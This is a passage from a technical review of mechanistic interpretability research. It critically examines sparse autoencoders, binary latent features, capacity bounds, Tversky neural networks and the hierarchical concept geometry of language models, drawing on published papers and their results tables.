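Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*. They define representational atoms as a list of directions for which each activation vector is a weighted sum of at most *K* of them, and the atoms are distinct enough that only one such sum fits.

Fidelity measures the first property as the share of the variance in the activations that the atoms explain. For the second, Hu and colleagues adapt a classical result about sparse sums. If μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms, the sum is unique when

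$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

If two different sums of at most *K* atoms gave the same activation vector, their difference would be a sum of at most 2*K* atoms that equals zero, and cosines below this limit make that impossible. The limit is 1/3 when *K* is 2, and 1/99 when *K* is 50. The pentagon, whose largest absolute cosine is 0.81, meets the condition only when *K* is 1, which agrees with the error that two active features caused. (Hu and colleagues compute the cosines after rescaling the space, because activations share a dominant direction that makes unrelated vectors look alike.)

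Real dictionaries never meet the condition for every pair, so Hu and colleagues measure how close they come. For a given share *q*, they set μ to a cosine that a share *q* of the pairs don't exceed, and *K* to a number of active latents that a share *q* of the inputs don't exceed. Stability is the largest *q* for which the condition holds with these values.

They also designed a new SAE, BiJumpReLU, which keeps a latent if its value is far enough above or below zero, so strengths can be negative. The table gives the average results, in per cent, for six layers of Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's published set of SAEs.

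| SAE | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | 72.2 | 67.9 |
| Gemma Scope, 65,000 latents | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| TopK, 50 active | 88.7 | 39.3 |
| AbsTopK (TopK with negative strengths), 50 active | 88.1 | 39.1 |
| JumpReLU | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 |

BiJumpReLU had the highest average on both measures in all eight combinations of model and data, including two image generators. But stability depends heavily on how many latents are active. Reducing TopK's active latents from 50 to 20 raised its stability from 39.3 to 84.9 but lowered its fidelity to 79.6. In this model's 2,304-dimensional space, about 37 per cent of random pairs of directions have a cosine between −1/99 and 1/99, so random directions would have scored almost as well on stability as TopK with 50 latents. They would score 99.8 if nearly every input used at most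 eight of them.

The SAEs' high fidelity scores also don't show that the atoms are the network's own units. Hu and colleagues trained each SAE with about 221,000 latents on 300,000 activation vectors per layer. That isn't far from one latent per input, the point at which Dorrell's theory predicts good reconstructions with very few active latents. BiJumpReLU's advantage over the other SAEs of the same width is still informative.

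The mathematical results also don't show that SAEs find the attributes inside a network. Even with a stability of 99.8, some 50 million pairs of atoms can exceed the limit, probably including pairs with related meanings. The uniqueness theorem applies to a given dictionary, so it doesn't rule out a different one that works equally well. The proof of a second theorem shows that an SAE with thresholds can identify which atoms are active and with which sign, though their exact strengths can still be wrong. But this theorem assumes that the SAE's weights already contain the true atoms, and it doesn't guarantee that training would find those weights. "Stability" therefore doesn't mean that another training run or a larger dictionary would produce the same atoms, so it doesn't answer the objection from Leask and colleagues.

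Hu and colleagues found that more stable SAEs had latents that were easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of data, model and SAE. A language model scored ten latents from each combination by judging how many of up to ten examples fitted one meaning, and people checked its answers. This scoring favours latents that are rarely active, because a latent with only one example automatically gets a perfect score.

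### Comparing atoms with human attributes

HowNet is a database in which experts have described words and phrases using a fixed list of basic units of meaning called sememes, such as *morning*, *bacteria* or *capital*. An entry either has a sememe or lacks it, so sememes are attributes in the strict sense, and each defines the set of entries that have it. Hu and colleagues likewise represented each atom by the set of entries that activate it. They searched every layer of three language models for atoms matching the 2,135 sememes that have at least two entries.

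They scored each match with F1, which combines precision (the share of the atom's entries that have the sememe) and recall (the share of the sememe's entries that the atom covers). The highest score is 1. They then built combinations of atoms by starting with the best atom and repeatedly adding the one that improved F1 most. A combination covers every entry that activates at least one of its atoms.

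| Model | F1, best single atom | F1, combination | Average number of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.31 | 0.81 | 62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.35 | 0.82 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.78 | 58 |

Only about 1 per cent of the sememes matched a single atom, and most needed more than six atoms, usually from different layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the best single atom covered 23 per cent of a sememe's entries on average, while a combination of atoms covered 99 per cent with the same precision. The sememe *Malawi* needed two atoms, which together covered its eight entries and also "Kwacha", the country's currency. *Morning* needed 40, which also covered "sunset" and "night job". Hu and colleagues conclude that the models compose human concepts from these finer atoms.

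The result does show that these dictionaries aren't lists of human attributes. Two HowNet entries that share a sememe often have no latent in common, so counting shared latents would miss many of the similarities that HowNet records. But the test doesn't show whether the network lacks an attribute or the SAE has split it. If an SAE has divided *morning* among dozens of narrow latents, it takes dozens of them to cover the attribute, even if the network has a single direction for it.

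The combinations' high scores are also easier to reach than they look. For Gemma 2 2B, each layer's SAE had about 147,000 latents for about 123,000 entries, and a combination could contain up to 800 atoms from any of the 26 layers. With enough narrow atoms, a search can assemble almost any set, much as additive clustering can fit any table if it has an attribute for every pair. The search admitted atoms with a precision of at least 0.5. If every entry had an atom that covered it and only one other entry, even a random set could reach a precision of about 0.5 with full recall, for an F1 of 0.67. Running the search on random sets of the same sizes would show how much of the 0.81 reflects meaning. Hu and colleagues instead checked whether F1 rises with the range of layers a combination spans, and found almost no correlation.

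A linear probe for each sememe would be a more direct test, as it was for first letters. If one direction separated the entries with *morning* from the rest, including entries the probe hadn't seen in training, the attribute would be available to the network even though 40 atoms share it. Removing that direction would show whether the network uses the attribute.

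## What is lost when features may only be on or off?

The latents of a sparse autoencoder resemble attributes, except that each varies in strength. Several research groups have removed this difference by allowing only the values zero and one, which tests whether the network's concepts are sets of attributes. If they are, the exact strengths carry little information, and an autoencoder that ignores them should lose little.

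The opposite inference is much weaker, because on-or-off latents can also represent a continuous quantity. Suppose the quantity is age, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single latent for *above 1/2* lets the decoder output either 1/4 or 3/4, which explains 75 per cent of the variance. With *n* evenly spaced thresholds, the decoder can output *n* + 1 values, and the share of variance explained is $1 - 1/(n+1)^2$.

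| Latents | Thresholds | Variance explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 75 |
| 2 | 1/3, 2/3 | 89 |
| 3 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 94 |
| 7 | 1/8, 1/4, …, 7/8 | 98 |

These latents form a chain of overlapping sets, like the ranges that additive clustering found among the digits. A real attribute needs only one latent and leaves no error. The number of latents and their meaning are therefore as informative as the size of the error.

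### Zero-or-one sparse autoencoders

Many latents in ordinary SAEs make sense only when they are strongly active, a known weakness that was the starting point for *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025). In a small language model, one latent responded to explanatory comments in Python code in the top 70% of its activation range, but to all sorts of text at lower strengths. An SAE could also encode information in the exact strengths, which someone reading only the latent's name would miss.

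Their binary version keeps the *k* highest values, as TopK does, and replaces each positive value with 1. The reconstruction is a constant plus the sum of at most *k* directions. This is the semi-binary factorisation from an earlier section, with the added requirements that no input has more than *k* attributes and that a simple encoder can compute them from the activations.

The usual way to train a network is to adjust each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error. This fails when features must be 0 or 1, because a tiny change almost never turns a 0 into a 1, so the calculated effect is zero. Quirke and colleagues use a technique called a straight-through estimator, which computes the output with the exact 0 or 1 but calculates the adjustments as if the jump between them were a smooth S-shaped curve.

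Most of the experiments used transcoders, which are built like SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. These transcoders also had a direct linear path from input to output, so graded information could bypass the binary latents.

To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent from examples and then use the description to judge whether the latent was active on a highlighted piece of text. Binary latents scored at least as well as continuous ones in every layer and for every *k* they tested. But when they weighted latents by how often each was active, continuous latents scored slightly higher. Some latents in the binary transcoder were active very often, one of them on more than half of the text, and these rarely made sense. No continuous latent was active on more than a tenth of the text.

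The scores also make the latents look better than they are. One binary latent for the word "search" and related words got a perfect score, although it stayed off for several occurrences of "search". The test didn't detect this because its negative examples were random pieces of text, which rarely contain the word.

Binary latents explained less of the variance than continuous ones. Quirke and colleagues also replaced the language model's layers with the transcoders that imitate them and measured next-token loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next word a lower probability. The loss rose more with binary latents than with ordinary TopK ones.

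The result was different for recognising categories. Sparse probing tests this by having a classifier detect a concept from a few latents. The table gives the scores for both kinds of transcoder after further training adapted them to the language model.

| Layer | Continuous latents | Binary latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

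The strengths thus seem to matter for rebuilding the activations and predicting the next word, but less for deciding whether a concept is present. Binary latents are also most likely to do well on sparse probing, because it tests only yes-or-no distinctions.

Quirke and colleagues concluded that they couldn't recommend binary latents for most purposes. They think the information in weak activations moved into the frequent latents, and they suspect, but can't prove, that no method can break activations down completely into features with one meaning each. The age example suggests a less pessimistic explanation. With three thresholds, *above 1/4* is on for 75 per cent of inputs and would be hard to name on its own. If some of the frequent latents are thresholds of this kind, the network's features may be interpretable but graded. Quirke and colleagues propose mixing binary and continuous latents,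 because each kind suits some concepts better.

### The Binary Autoencoder

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, are more optimistic about a similar design. Their autoencoder switches a latent on whenever its encoder value is zero or more, so the number of active latents can vary. To keep it low, they penalise the entropy of the latents over a batch of 512 inputs:

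$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the batch for which latent *i* is on. A latent on for half of the inputs adds 0.5, one on for 1 per cent adds 0.07, and one always on or always off adds nothing. The entropies of single latents add up to the total only if the latents are independent, so a second penalty discourages pairs that tend to be on together. In principle, this penalizes nested attributes such as *bird* and *animal*, whose latents would be on together more often than chance.

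The method estimated the entropy accurately on artificial vectors, each the sum of a random selection from a known list of directions. It can therefore measure discrete structure where it exists. The comparison with ordinary SAEs below uses the language model Llama 3.2-1B.

| Layer and measure | Binary | TopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11: reconstruction error | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| 11: latents with an interpretability score above zero | 3,882 | 2,540 | 1,177 |
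| 11: average score | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 14: reconstruction error | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| 14: latents with an interpretability score above zero | 3,963 | 1,900 | 1,423 |
| 14: average score | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Cho and colleagues see no significant loss of information compared with the other autoencoders. That is fair for TopK, but the ReLU autoencoder's error in layer 14 was more than a thousand times smaller than the binary autoencoder's. The binary autoencoder has many interpretable latents because the criterion is lenient and counts any score above zero. Its average score was below TopK's.

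Another of their experiments measures more directly how much is lost when values can only be on or off. They kept the number of decoder directions fixed but let several bits together set each direction's strength, like the digits of a binary number. These are the results for layer 11.

| Bits per direction | Possible strengths | Reconstruction error | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0110 | 5,464 |
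| 2 | 4 | 0.0077 | 4,195 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0070 | 3,023 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0066 | 2,841 |

A second bit reduced the error by 30 per cent, and four bits reduced it by 40 per cent. The additional strengths should have made little difference if every direction stood for a discrete attribute. The larger encoder may account for part of the gain, however. The number of active latents also fell by almost half. Cho and colleagues explain that their autoencoder splits continuous quantities, such as colour values, into several on-or-off latents, and that the extra bits merge these again.

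The paper also reports that the number of active binary latents roughly doubled, from 3,012 in layer 5 to 6,120 in layer 14, and suggests that later layers contain more continuous quantities. But a transcoder with graded latents showed a steeper rise, from 335 to 3,401, so the increase may have another cause.

### Reading concepts from signs

Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* does without an autoencoder and treats each of the network's own dimensions as on or off, depending on whether its activation is positive or negative. It covers 175 categories, such as animals, emotions and professions, with 50 example words for each. A dimension belongs to a category's pattern if its sign separates the examples well from the rest of the vocabulary. Any other word's score for that category is the share of the pattern's dimensions on which the word has the expected sign.

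In four language models, scores based on signs ranked members of a category above other words in 97.5 to 99.3 per cent of comparisons. A trained linear probe raised the figure from 98.1 to 99.97 per cent. In a vocabulary of 248,000 entries, that would reduce the number of wrong words ranked above the average member from about 4,600 to about 75, though Nalagatla regards the improvement as almost no gain.

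The next test kept only the signs of the final layer's activations, setting every magnitude to 1, to measure how well the signs preserve the model's predictions. The full model's top-ranked word stayed first for 38 to 63 per cent of 200 prompts, depending on the model, and stayed in the top five for 60 to 93 per cent. The signs would preserve much of the predictions in a continuous space too, because a vector of signs has a cosine of about 0.8 with the original if the activations follow a bell curve.

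Nalagatla also reversed the signs in a category's pattern in a late layer while the models were generating text. This sharply lowered the scores the models gave to the category's words as next words, whereas reversing the same number of randomly chosen signs had almost no effect. The experiment shows that the pattern affects the output, but not that the network represents the category with on-or-off features. Reversing hundreds of signs also moves the activation vector far in the direction opposite to the category, which would lower the scores even if the network represented the category by degree.

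The effect appeared only when at least 200 to 500 dimensions changed sign together, so no single dimension works as an attribute such as *animal*. The number of matching signs is also a graded quantity, with hundreds of levels. The method for finding patterns without labels is very permissive, because it produced a supposedly valid feature from each of 1,500 random starting words.

The count alone doesn't show whether the network's own axes are special. To test that, it would have to be repeated after a random rotation. De Varda and colleagues found only a small advantage for the original axes in their comparison.

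### Do on-or-off features save space?

A network might have a reason to prefer on-or-off features if it could store more of them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that it gains hardly any room this way. They consider *m* binary features, each with its own direction in *d* dimensions, of which at most *k* are on at once. For every feature, a linear readout with a threshold must always tell "on" from "off". As long as *k* is smaller than the square root of *m*, the number of dimensions must be at least of the order of

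$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

and a number of the order of $k^2\log m$ is enough.

The number of dimensions needed grows much faster with the number of features on at once than with the total number of features. Squaring the total roughly doubles the dimensions needed, while doubling the number on at once nearly quadruples them. This is because interference from the *k* active features can add up, so each must change another feature's readout by no more than roughly 1/*k*. Keeping directions this close to right angles takes about *k*² dimensions.

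Nearly the same bounds hold for graded features that a linear readout must recover to within a fixed error. Adding a constant and a function such as ReLU to the readout doesn't reduce the number of dimensions needed by much. Only a more elaborate non-linear decoder could work with far fewer, of the order of $k\log(m/k)$. A shortage of neurons therefore doesn't favour on-or-off attributes over graded dimensions. The bounds leave out constant factors and apply only to readouts that never fail, so they can't be used to work out how many features a particular model can hold.

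### Networks trained with discrete parts

An autoencoder fitted to a trained network can only approximate what the network already does. Researchers can also build discrete units into a network and train it to use them.

Tamkin and colleagues restricted features to on or off in their work on codebook features. They inserted layers that compare the activation vector with a learned list of vectors, the codebook, and switch the *k* entries with the highest cosine similarity fully on. They then trained the network further with these layers. According to Quirke and colleagues, the resulting features were highly interpretable and could steer the model.

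The vision-language model in *Lngram v2* (Zheng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allows a more precise estimate of how much such codes retain. In two layers, the model turns the activation vector into 128 four-bit codes and uses them to retrieve entries from an added memory.

To find out what the codes contain, they predicted the concepts in 3,000 photographs and their captions from the most similar codes among 7,000 others, and repeated this with the full activations. They subtracted what the image's source and the position within it could predict. The codes kept 82 to 84 per cent of the full activations' remaining predictive performance in an early layer, and 66 to 74 per cent in a middle one.

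Some single codes were associated with a concept, including one that raised the probability of a giraffe from 2.4 to 21.7 per cent. But all 128 codes together predicted between 2 and 12 times as well as the best single one, so most of the information lay in combinations. The model also kept its ordinary continuous activations alongside the codes, so it never had to fit all its information into the bits.

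Vector quantisation goes further and replaces a whole activation vector with a single entry from a codebook. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that derived the capacity bounds, used it in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* to predict layer 12 activations from layer 8 activations. Unlike in the codebook features method, their codebook is part of a separate network, fitted to an already trained model.

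To test whether the entries matter, they removed an entry's direction from the representation of a film review and had a classifier label the review as positive or negative. With the language model RoBERTa, accuracy fell to 8 per cent. Removing the direction of the most active SAE latent instead left accuracy at 87 per cent for an SAE with 4,096 latents and 23 per cent for one with 2,048.

Guessing would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 8 per cent means the removal reversed most answers instead of erasing the information. A codebook entry resembles a complete activation vector, so removing its direction can take away much more than removing the direction of a single latent. The result also does not show how much one loses by using discrete entries, because the part of the network that makes the prediction also receives the original vectors.

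### Winner-take-all layers

Under some conditions, a discrete layer has to learn the right attributes. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) studies a network whose last hidden layer is divided into several groups of neurons. In each group, the neuron with the highest value outputs 1 and the others output 0. The data depend on hidden factors such as shape and colour, each with a fixed number of categories.

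They proved that each group ends up representing one factor, with one neuron per category, if the following conditions hold:

- The input contains enough information to determine every factor.
- There are as many groups as factors, and as many neurons in each group as the factor has categories.
- The network perfectly predicts the answers to enough different tasks, each of which depends on a weighted sum of the categories.

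In Johnston and Fusi's experiment, many tasks determined which space of quantities the network represented, but not the axes of that space. Here, the winner-take-all rule also determines the axes.

Training doesn't always reach this solution. On pictures of coloured shapes, with more neurons than necessary, three of five runs recovered all 29 categories, and the other two recovered 26 and 28. Gutheil and colleagues had to add a penalty on the output weights to get results this good. They also tried softmax, the graded version of winner-take-all common in ordinary networks, but its outputs were too blurred to recover the factors. This suggests that the hard limit of one winner produced the attributes, and that training on many tasks would not have been enough without it.

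The experiment divided two of the factors in these pictures, horizontal and vertical position, into eight categories each. With one neuron per position, two neighbouring positions are represented as no more alike than two at opposite edges. A network could do the tasks perfectly while this layer lost all information about nearness, because the tasks treated positions as unordered categories.

### Tversky neural networks

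The most direct attempt to build shared features into a network uses Tversky's contrast model, which measures similarity by adding up shared features and subtracting unshared ones. The original model treats each item as a set of features. A feature is either in the set or not, so ordinary training, which makes small adjustments, can't change which features an item has. *Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) solves this by representing both items and features as vectors.

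The network learns a feature bank, which is a list of feature vectors. An item has a feature if the dot product of their vectors is positive, and a larger dot product means it has the feature more strongly. If two items share a feature, the network combines their strengths, for example by multiplying them. If only one item has the feature, the network uses that item's strength. As long as each item keeps the same features, the result changes smoothly with the vectors, so gradient descent can adjust them.

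Take two items, *a* = (2, 3) and *b* = (1, −1), and a bank of three features.

| Feature vector | Dot product with *a* | Dot product with *b* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | shared: 2·1 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | −1 | only *a*: 3 |
| (0, −1) | −3 | 1 | only *b*: 1 |

Suppose *a* and *b* share features with a total strength of 2, while *a* alone has features with a strength of 3 and *b* alone has features with a strength of 1. If shared features have a weight of 1, features of the first item alone 0.5, and features of the second item alone 0.25, the similarity of *a* to *b* is 2 − 0.5·3 − 0.25·1 = 0.25, and that of *b* to *a* is 2 − 0.5·1 − 0.25·3 = 0.75. So *b*, which has less total strength, is more similar to *a* than *a* is to *b*, just as people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. A network learns these weights too, and in the trained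 networks the input's own features counted for more than those of the item it was compared with, as Tversky had assumed about people.

A Tversky layer computes the similarity of its input to a set of learned prototypes, one for each possible answer. Doumbouya and colleagues first used it as the last layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 and trained it to recognise bird species. The layer raised accuracy from 36.0 to 44.9 per cent when they froze the rest of the pretrained network, but only from 83.6 to 83.7 per cent when they trained the whole network further.

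The Tversky layer had more parameters than the linear layer it replaced. It can also compute functions that no single linear layer can, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Some of the gain with the frozen network may therefore come from using a non-linear layer there, whether or not that layer compares features.

They also tested the language model GPT-2 on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. The table gives the perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better. Some versions used the model's word vectors as prototypes, while the others learned separate ones.

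| Training | Word vectors as prototypes | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, Tversky | Change in parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | no | 134.1 | 117.6 | −28.5 |
| From scratch | yes | 136.0 | 125.9 | −34.8 |
| From the released model | no | 34.9 | 32.3 | +7.7 |
| From the released model | yes | 20.0 | 20.5 | +20.2 |

The models trained from scratch saved parameters because all their Tversky layers, including those that replaced parts of the attention blocks, shared one feature bank. These results are the most favourable, although the best model in the table is an ordinary one. They come from weak models trained for 50 passes over the same small dataset, where a smaller model may do better simply because it memorises less.

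Even a Tversky network combines sets with graded dimensions, so its features aren't quite discrete attributes. An item either has a feature or doesn't, but two real-valued vectors determine which, and similarity also depends on how strongly each item has its features. Two items with the same features can therefore differ in how similar they are to a third.

Ordinary GPT-2 has no feature bank and compares its final activation vector with the word vectors by dot product. The Tversky version's success shows that training can make good use of shared features when the design provides them, but it is not evidence that a network without that design represents its concepts in the same way.

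## Can a language model's categories be written as lists of attributes?

A dictionary might define a bird of prey as a bird that hunts. If a language model represents the category this way, researchers should be able to find *bird* and *hunts* in its vectors and combine them. Single latents of sparse autoencoders rarely matched the human-defined attributes in HowNet, but researchers who already have an attribute in mind can search for it directly with labelled examples.

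### Thresholds on directions

In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) gives each attribute *m* a direction $d_m$ in activation space and a threshold $\tau_m$. An item with the vector *v* has the attribute if

$$v\cdot d_m \ge \tau_m$$

The points that pass one threshold form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region of points that pass every threshold on a list, so a narrower concept has a longer list. The values in the following table are invented.

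| Item | *Has feathers* (threshold 1) | *Hunts* (threshold 2) | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dove | 1.6 | 0.3 | bird |
| eagle | 1.8 | 2.5 | bird, predator, bird of prey |
| wolf | 0.1 | 2.9 | predator |
| cow | 0.2 | 0.4 | none of these |

This account combines the two descriptions of a concept, with continuous axes and discrete category membership. The dove and the eagle have different values for *has feathers*, but neither is more of a bird than the other. In the common-features model, by contrast, all items with an attribute have it to the same degree.

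If we subtract 1 from the first column and 2 from the second, both thresholds become zero and we can tell from the sign alone whether an item has the attribute. Xiong proves that one such shift works for all attributes at once if their directions are linearly independent.

The lists come from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that derives concepts from a table of objects and attributes. A formal concept pairs a set of objects with the set of all attributes they share, and no other object in the table may have all of those attributes. The dove and the eagle share only *has feathers*, and nothing else in the table has feathers, so they form a concept. The dove and the wolf don't, because they share no attributes, and all four objects in the table satisfy an empty list.

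The table contains four formal concepts: all four items, the birds, the predators and the eagle alone. They form a lattice, in which any two concepts have a meet (the broadest concept inside both) and a join (the narrowest concept that includes both). The meet of *bird* and *predator* is the eagle's concept, *bird of prey*, which has the attributes of both.

Real categories need longer lists than this. A swallow has feathers and hunts insects, but nobody calls it a bird of prey.

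Xiong also proves that thresholds on directions always produce a lattice. But any table of zeros and ones produces a lattice, even a random table, so the theorem is not evidence about language models. The evidence has to come from how well the thresholds predict which items have which attributes.

### How well the thresholds work

Xiong tested the account on five parts of WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. WordNet doesn't include attributes, so Xiong had GPT-4o list some for each part, such as *can fly* and *lays eggs*, and label every object with them. Xiong represented each object as a vector by averaging the last-layer activations for its name and synonyms. For each attribute, Xiong computed the direction that best separated the training objects with the attribute from those without it, and set the threshold halfway between the two groups' averages.

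These are the F1 scores, in per cent, for Llama 3.1 8B. The hierarchy baseline uses simple averages instead of the fitted directions.

| Part of WordNet | Objects | Attributes | F1, attributes | F1, hierarchy | F1, hierarchy, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
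| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

Random directions scored between 45 and 50 on the attributes. Gemma 7B scored within one point of Llama on these attributes, and Mistral 7B scored at most two points below Llama. Larger Llama models did better mainly on events and cognition.

The scores show that much of GPT-4o's information about these objects is available along straight directions in other models, but not that the attributes are two-valued. The same procedure would probably find a good direction for *heavier than 10 kilograms*, although weight has no natural break at 10 kilograms. A gap in the values around the threshold would be better evidence. Xiong plots the values for eight animal attributes and reports clear margins, but the procedure chooses each direction to separate the two groups, so a gap is only evidence if it appears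 among objects that weren't used to choose the direction.

For the hierarchy, Xiong predicted which concepts include which others. Each concept has a profile of values on all the attributes. A concept counts as part of a broader one if it scores well on the attributes that are strong in the broader one's profile. This method beat the baseline in every case except Mistral on plants, where it scored 57.1 and the baseline scored 60.5.

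However, the inclusion score is hard to read as a degree of membership. The profiles are scaled to length 1, so with 100 attributes a typical value is about 0.1. The formula then gives any pair of concepts a score between roughly 0.47 and 0.53. These scores can be used to rank pairs, but none is close to a clear yes or no.

The results for meets and joins are more doubtful. On samples of 200 pairs, Xiong's method ranked the correct WordNet answer higher than the baselines did. But its top answers for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" include "pony", "stallion" and "foal", although nothing is both a horse and a zebra. For each attribute, the graded formula for a meet takes the smaller of the two concepts' values. Suppose the attributes are having feathers and hunting, so that *bird* is (1, −1) and *predator* is (−1, 1). The formula gives (−1, −1), which describes something that neither has feathers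 nor hunts. The definition in terms of regions requires both attributes, which would mean taking the larger value.

### Hierarchy as right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, reached a stricter kind of attribute from a requirement about steering. A language model gives each word *y* in its vocabulary an output vector $g(y)$ and scores the word by the dot product of $g(y)$ with the final activation vector. Adding a vector *a* to the activations therefore multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by

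$$\exp\big(a\cdot(g(\text{dog})-g(\text{cat}))\big)$$

A vector *a* for *animal* should make animal words more likely without favouring one animal over another. The exponent then has to be zero for any two animal words, so all animal words have the same dot product with *a*. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero with *a*.

*Animal* is then a discrete attribute, which dogs and cats have to exactly the same degree. This follows from the requirement that steering should affect nothing else, but Park and colleagues expect trained models to meet that requirement only approximately, with values scattered around the two levels.

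The same requirement determines how narrower categories relate to broader ones. The vectors for *mammal* and *bird* have equal dot products with the vector for *animal*, so the difference between them is at right angles to the *animal* vector. The *mammal* vector is the *animal* vector plus a component at right angles to it, much as a narrower concept in Xiong's account has an additional threshold. A set of alternatives forms the corners of a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Four alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, normally form a tetrahedron.

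Similar shapes appear in neural collapse. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites work that extends neural collapse theory to language models by treating the possible next words as soft class labels.

Park and colleagues tested their theory on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma 2B's vocabulary. They first whitened the word vectors, which means rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. They then estimated each category's vector from some of its words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a value of 1 for members of a category and 0 for other words. Held-out nouns were close to 1 and random words were close to 0. This pattern disappeared when they shuffled the word vectors. Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

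*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method can't handle names that take up several vocabulary entries, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category *baseball player*.

### Nonsense categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the right angles and polytopes also appear where they shouldn't. They ran the original code on five categories of around a hundred unrelated objects each and got the same geometry. They also got it for animals with random, untrained word vectors. In addition, they found *joy* and *sadness* nearly at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

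Whitening and the large number of dimensions explain this. Suppose six words have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and a made-up category contains "spoon", "Tuesday" and "cloud". The category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0). A narrower category containing only "spoon" has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The difference between them is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with the broader category's vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The dot product would also be 0 for any other category of these words and any narrower category within it.

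Gemma 2B has about 256,000 vocabulary entries and only 2,048 dimensions, so the entries' vectors can't all be at right angles. But random directions in that many dimensions are typically close to right angles, with cosines of only about 0.02, so the result still holds approximately. The right angles are therefore poor evidence that a model represents a hierarchy. The test on held-out words is better evidence, because the known members of a random category don't help predict its other members.

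In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) repeated the right-angle test but, as a control, replaced each broader category with an unrelated one. The cosines moved well away from zero. However, this also happens with nonsense categories. If we replace the broader category above with the other three words, the cosine changes from 0 to −0.5. So the control shows only that the narrower category is contained in the broader one.

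Their main result is more informative because it predicts the pattern of a whole hierarchy. They assume that words fewer steps apart in WordNet occur together more often, and they confirmed this in text. They prove that, for a balanced tree of organisms, the strongest pattern in the resulting word vectors depends mostly on how general a word is. The next strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and two weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

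Nava and Wyart found this order in vectors built from word counts and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, across many trees sampled from WordNet. The match was much closer than with shuffled labels, with or without whitening. Counts of neighbouring words, which vary by degree, can therefore produce something close to a series of yes-or-no questions, from broad to narrow. The counts also reproduce the near-right angles, so Nava and Wyart conclude that these angles need not come from a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

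The theory also implies that an analyst can't always recover a unique set of attributes. Splits at the same level have the same strength, so any rotation of the two axes describes the vectors for birds, fish, flowers and trees equally well. One analyst could report *bird or fish* and *flower or tree* as the attributes, and another could report two mixtures of them.

### Combined concepts as sums

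Xiong's regions say nothing about where an item lies once it has passed the thresholds. A stronger claim is that the vector of a combined concept is the sum of its parts. In 2023, Trager and colleagues tested this on CLIP, the model that matches images with captions. They approximated the vector for a phrase such as "red car" as

$$v_{\text{red car}} \approx v_0 + u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{car}}$$

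Here $v_0$ is the average over all combinations of colour and object. To find $u_{\text{red}}$, we average the vectors of all phrases with "red" and subtract $v_0$. With 10 colours and 20 objects, 31 vectors describe 200 phrases. Trager and colleagues called vectors like $u_{\text{red}}$ ideal words and used them to classify and retrieve images and to reduce bias.

Their method has to be given the colours and objects in advance. In 2024, Stein and colleagues presented compositional concept extraction, which looks for the parts without labels. They had noticed that the directions of concepts of different kinds, such as a colour and a shape, are nearly at right angles, while those of two colours are not. They built this into the search because the concepts that earlier unsupervised methods found didn't combine well.

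The sum leaves out the interaction between the parts, and Yang and colleagues later showed that training doesn't always remove this interaction. Some phrases also shouldn't be represented as sums. If "stone lion" were *stone* plus *lion*, it could pass every threshold for a lion, including the one for *hunts*.

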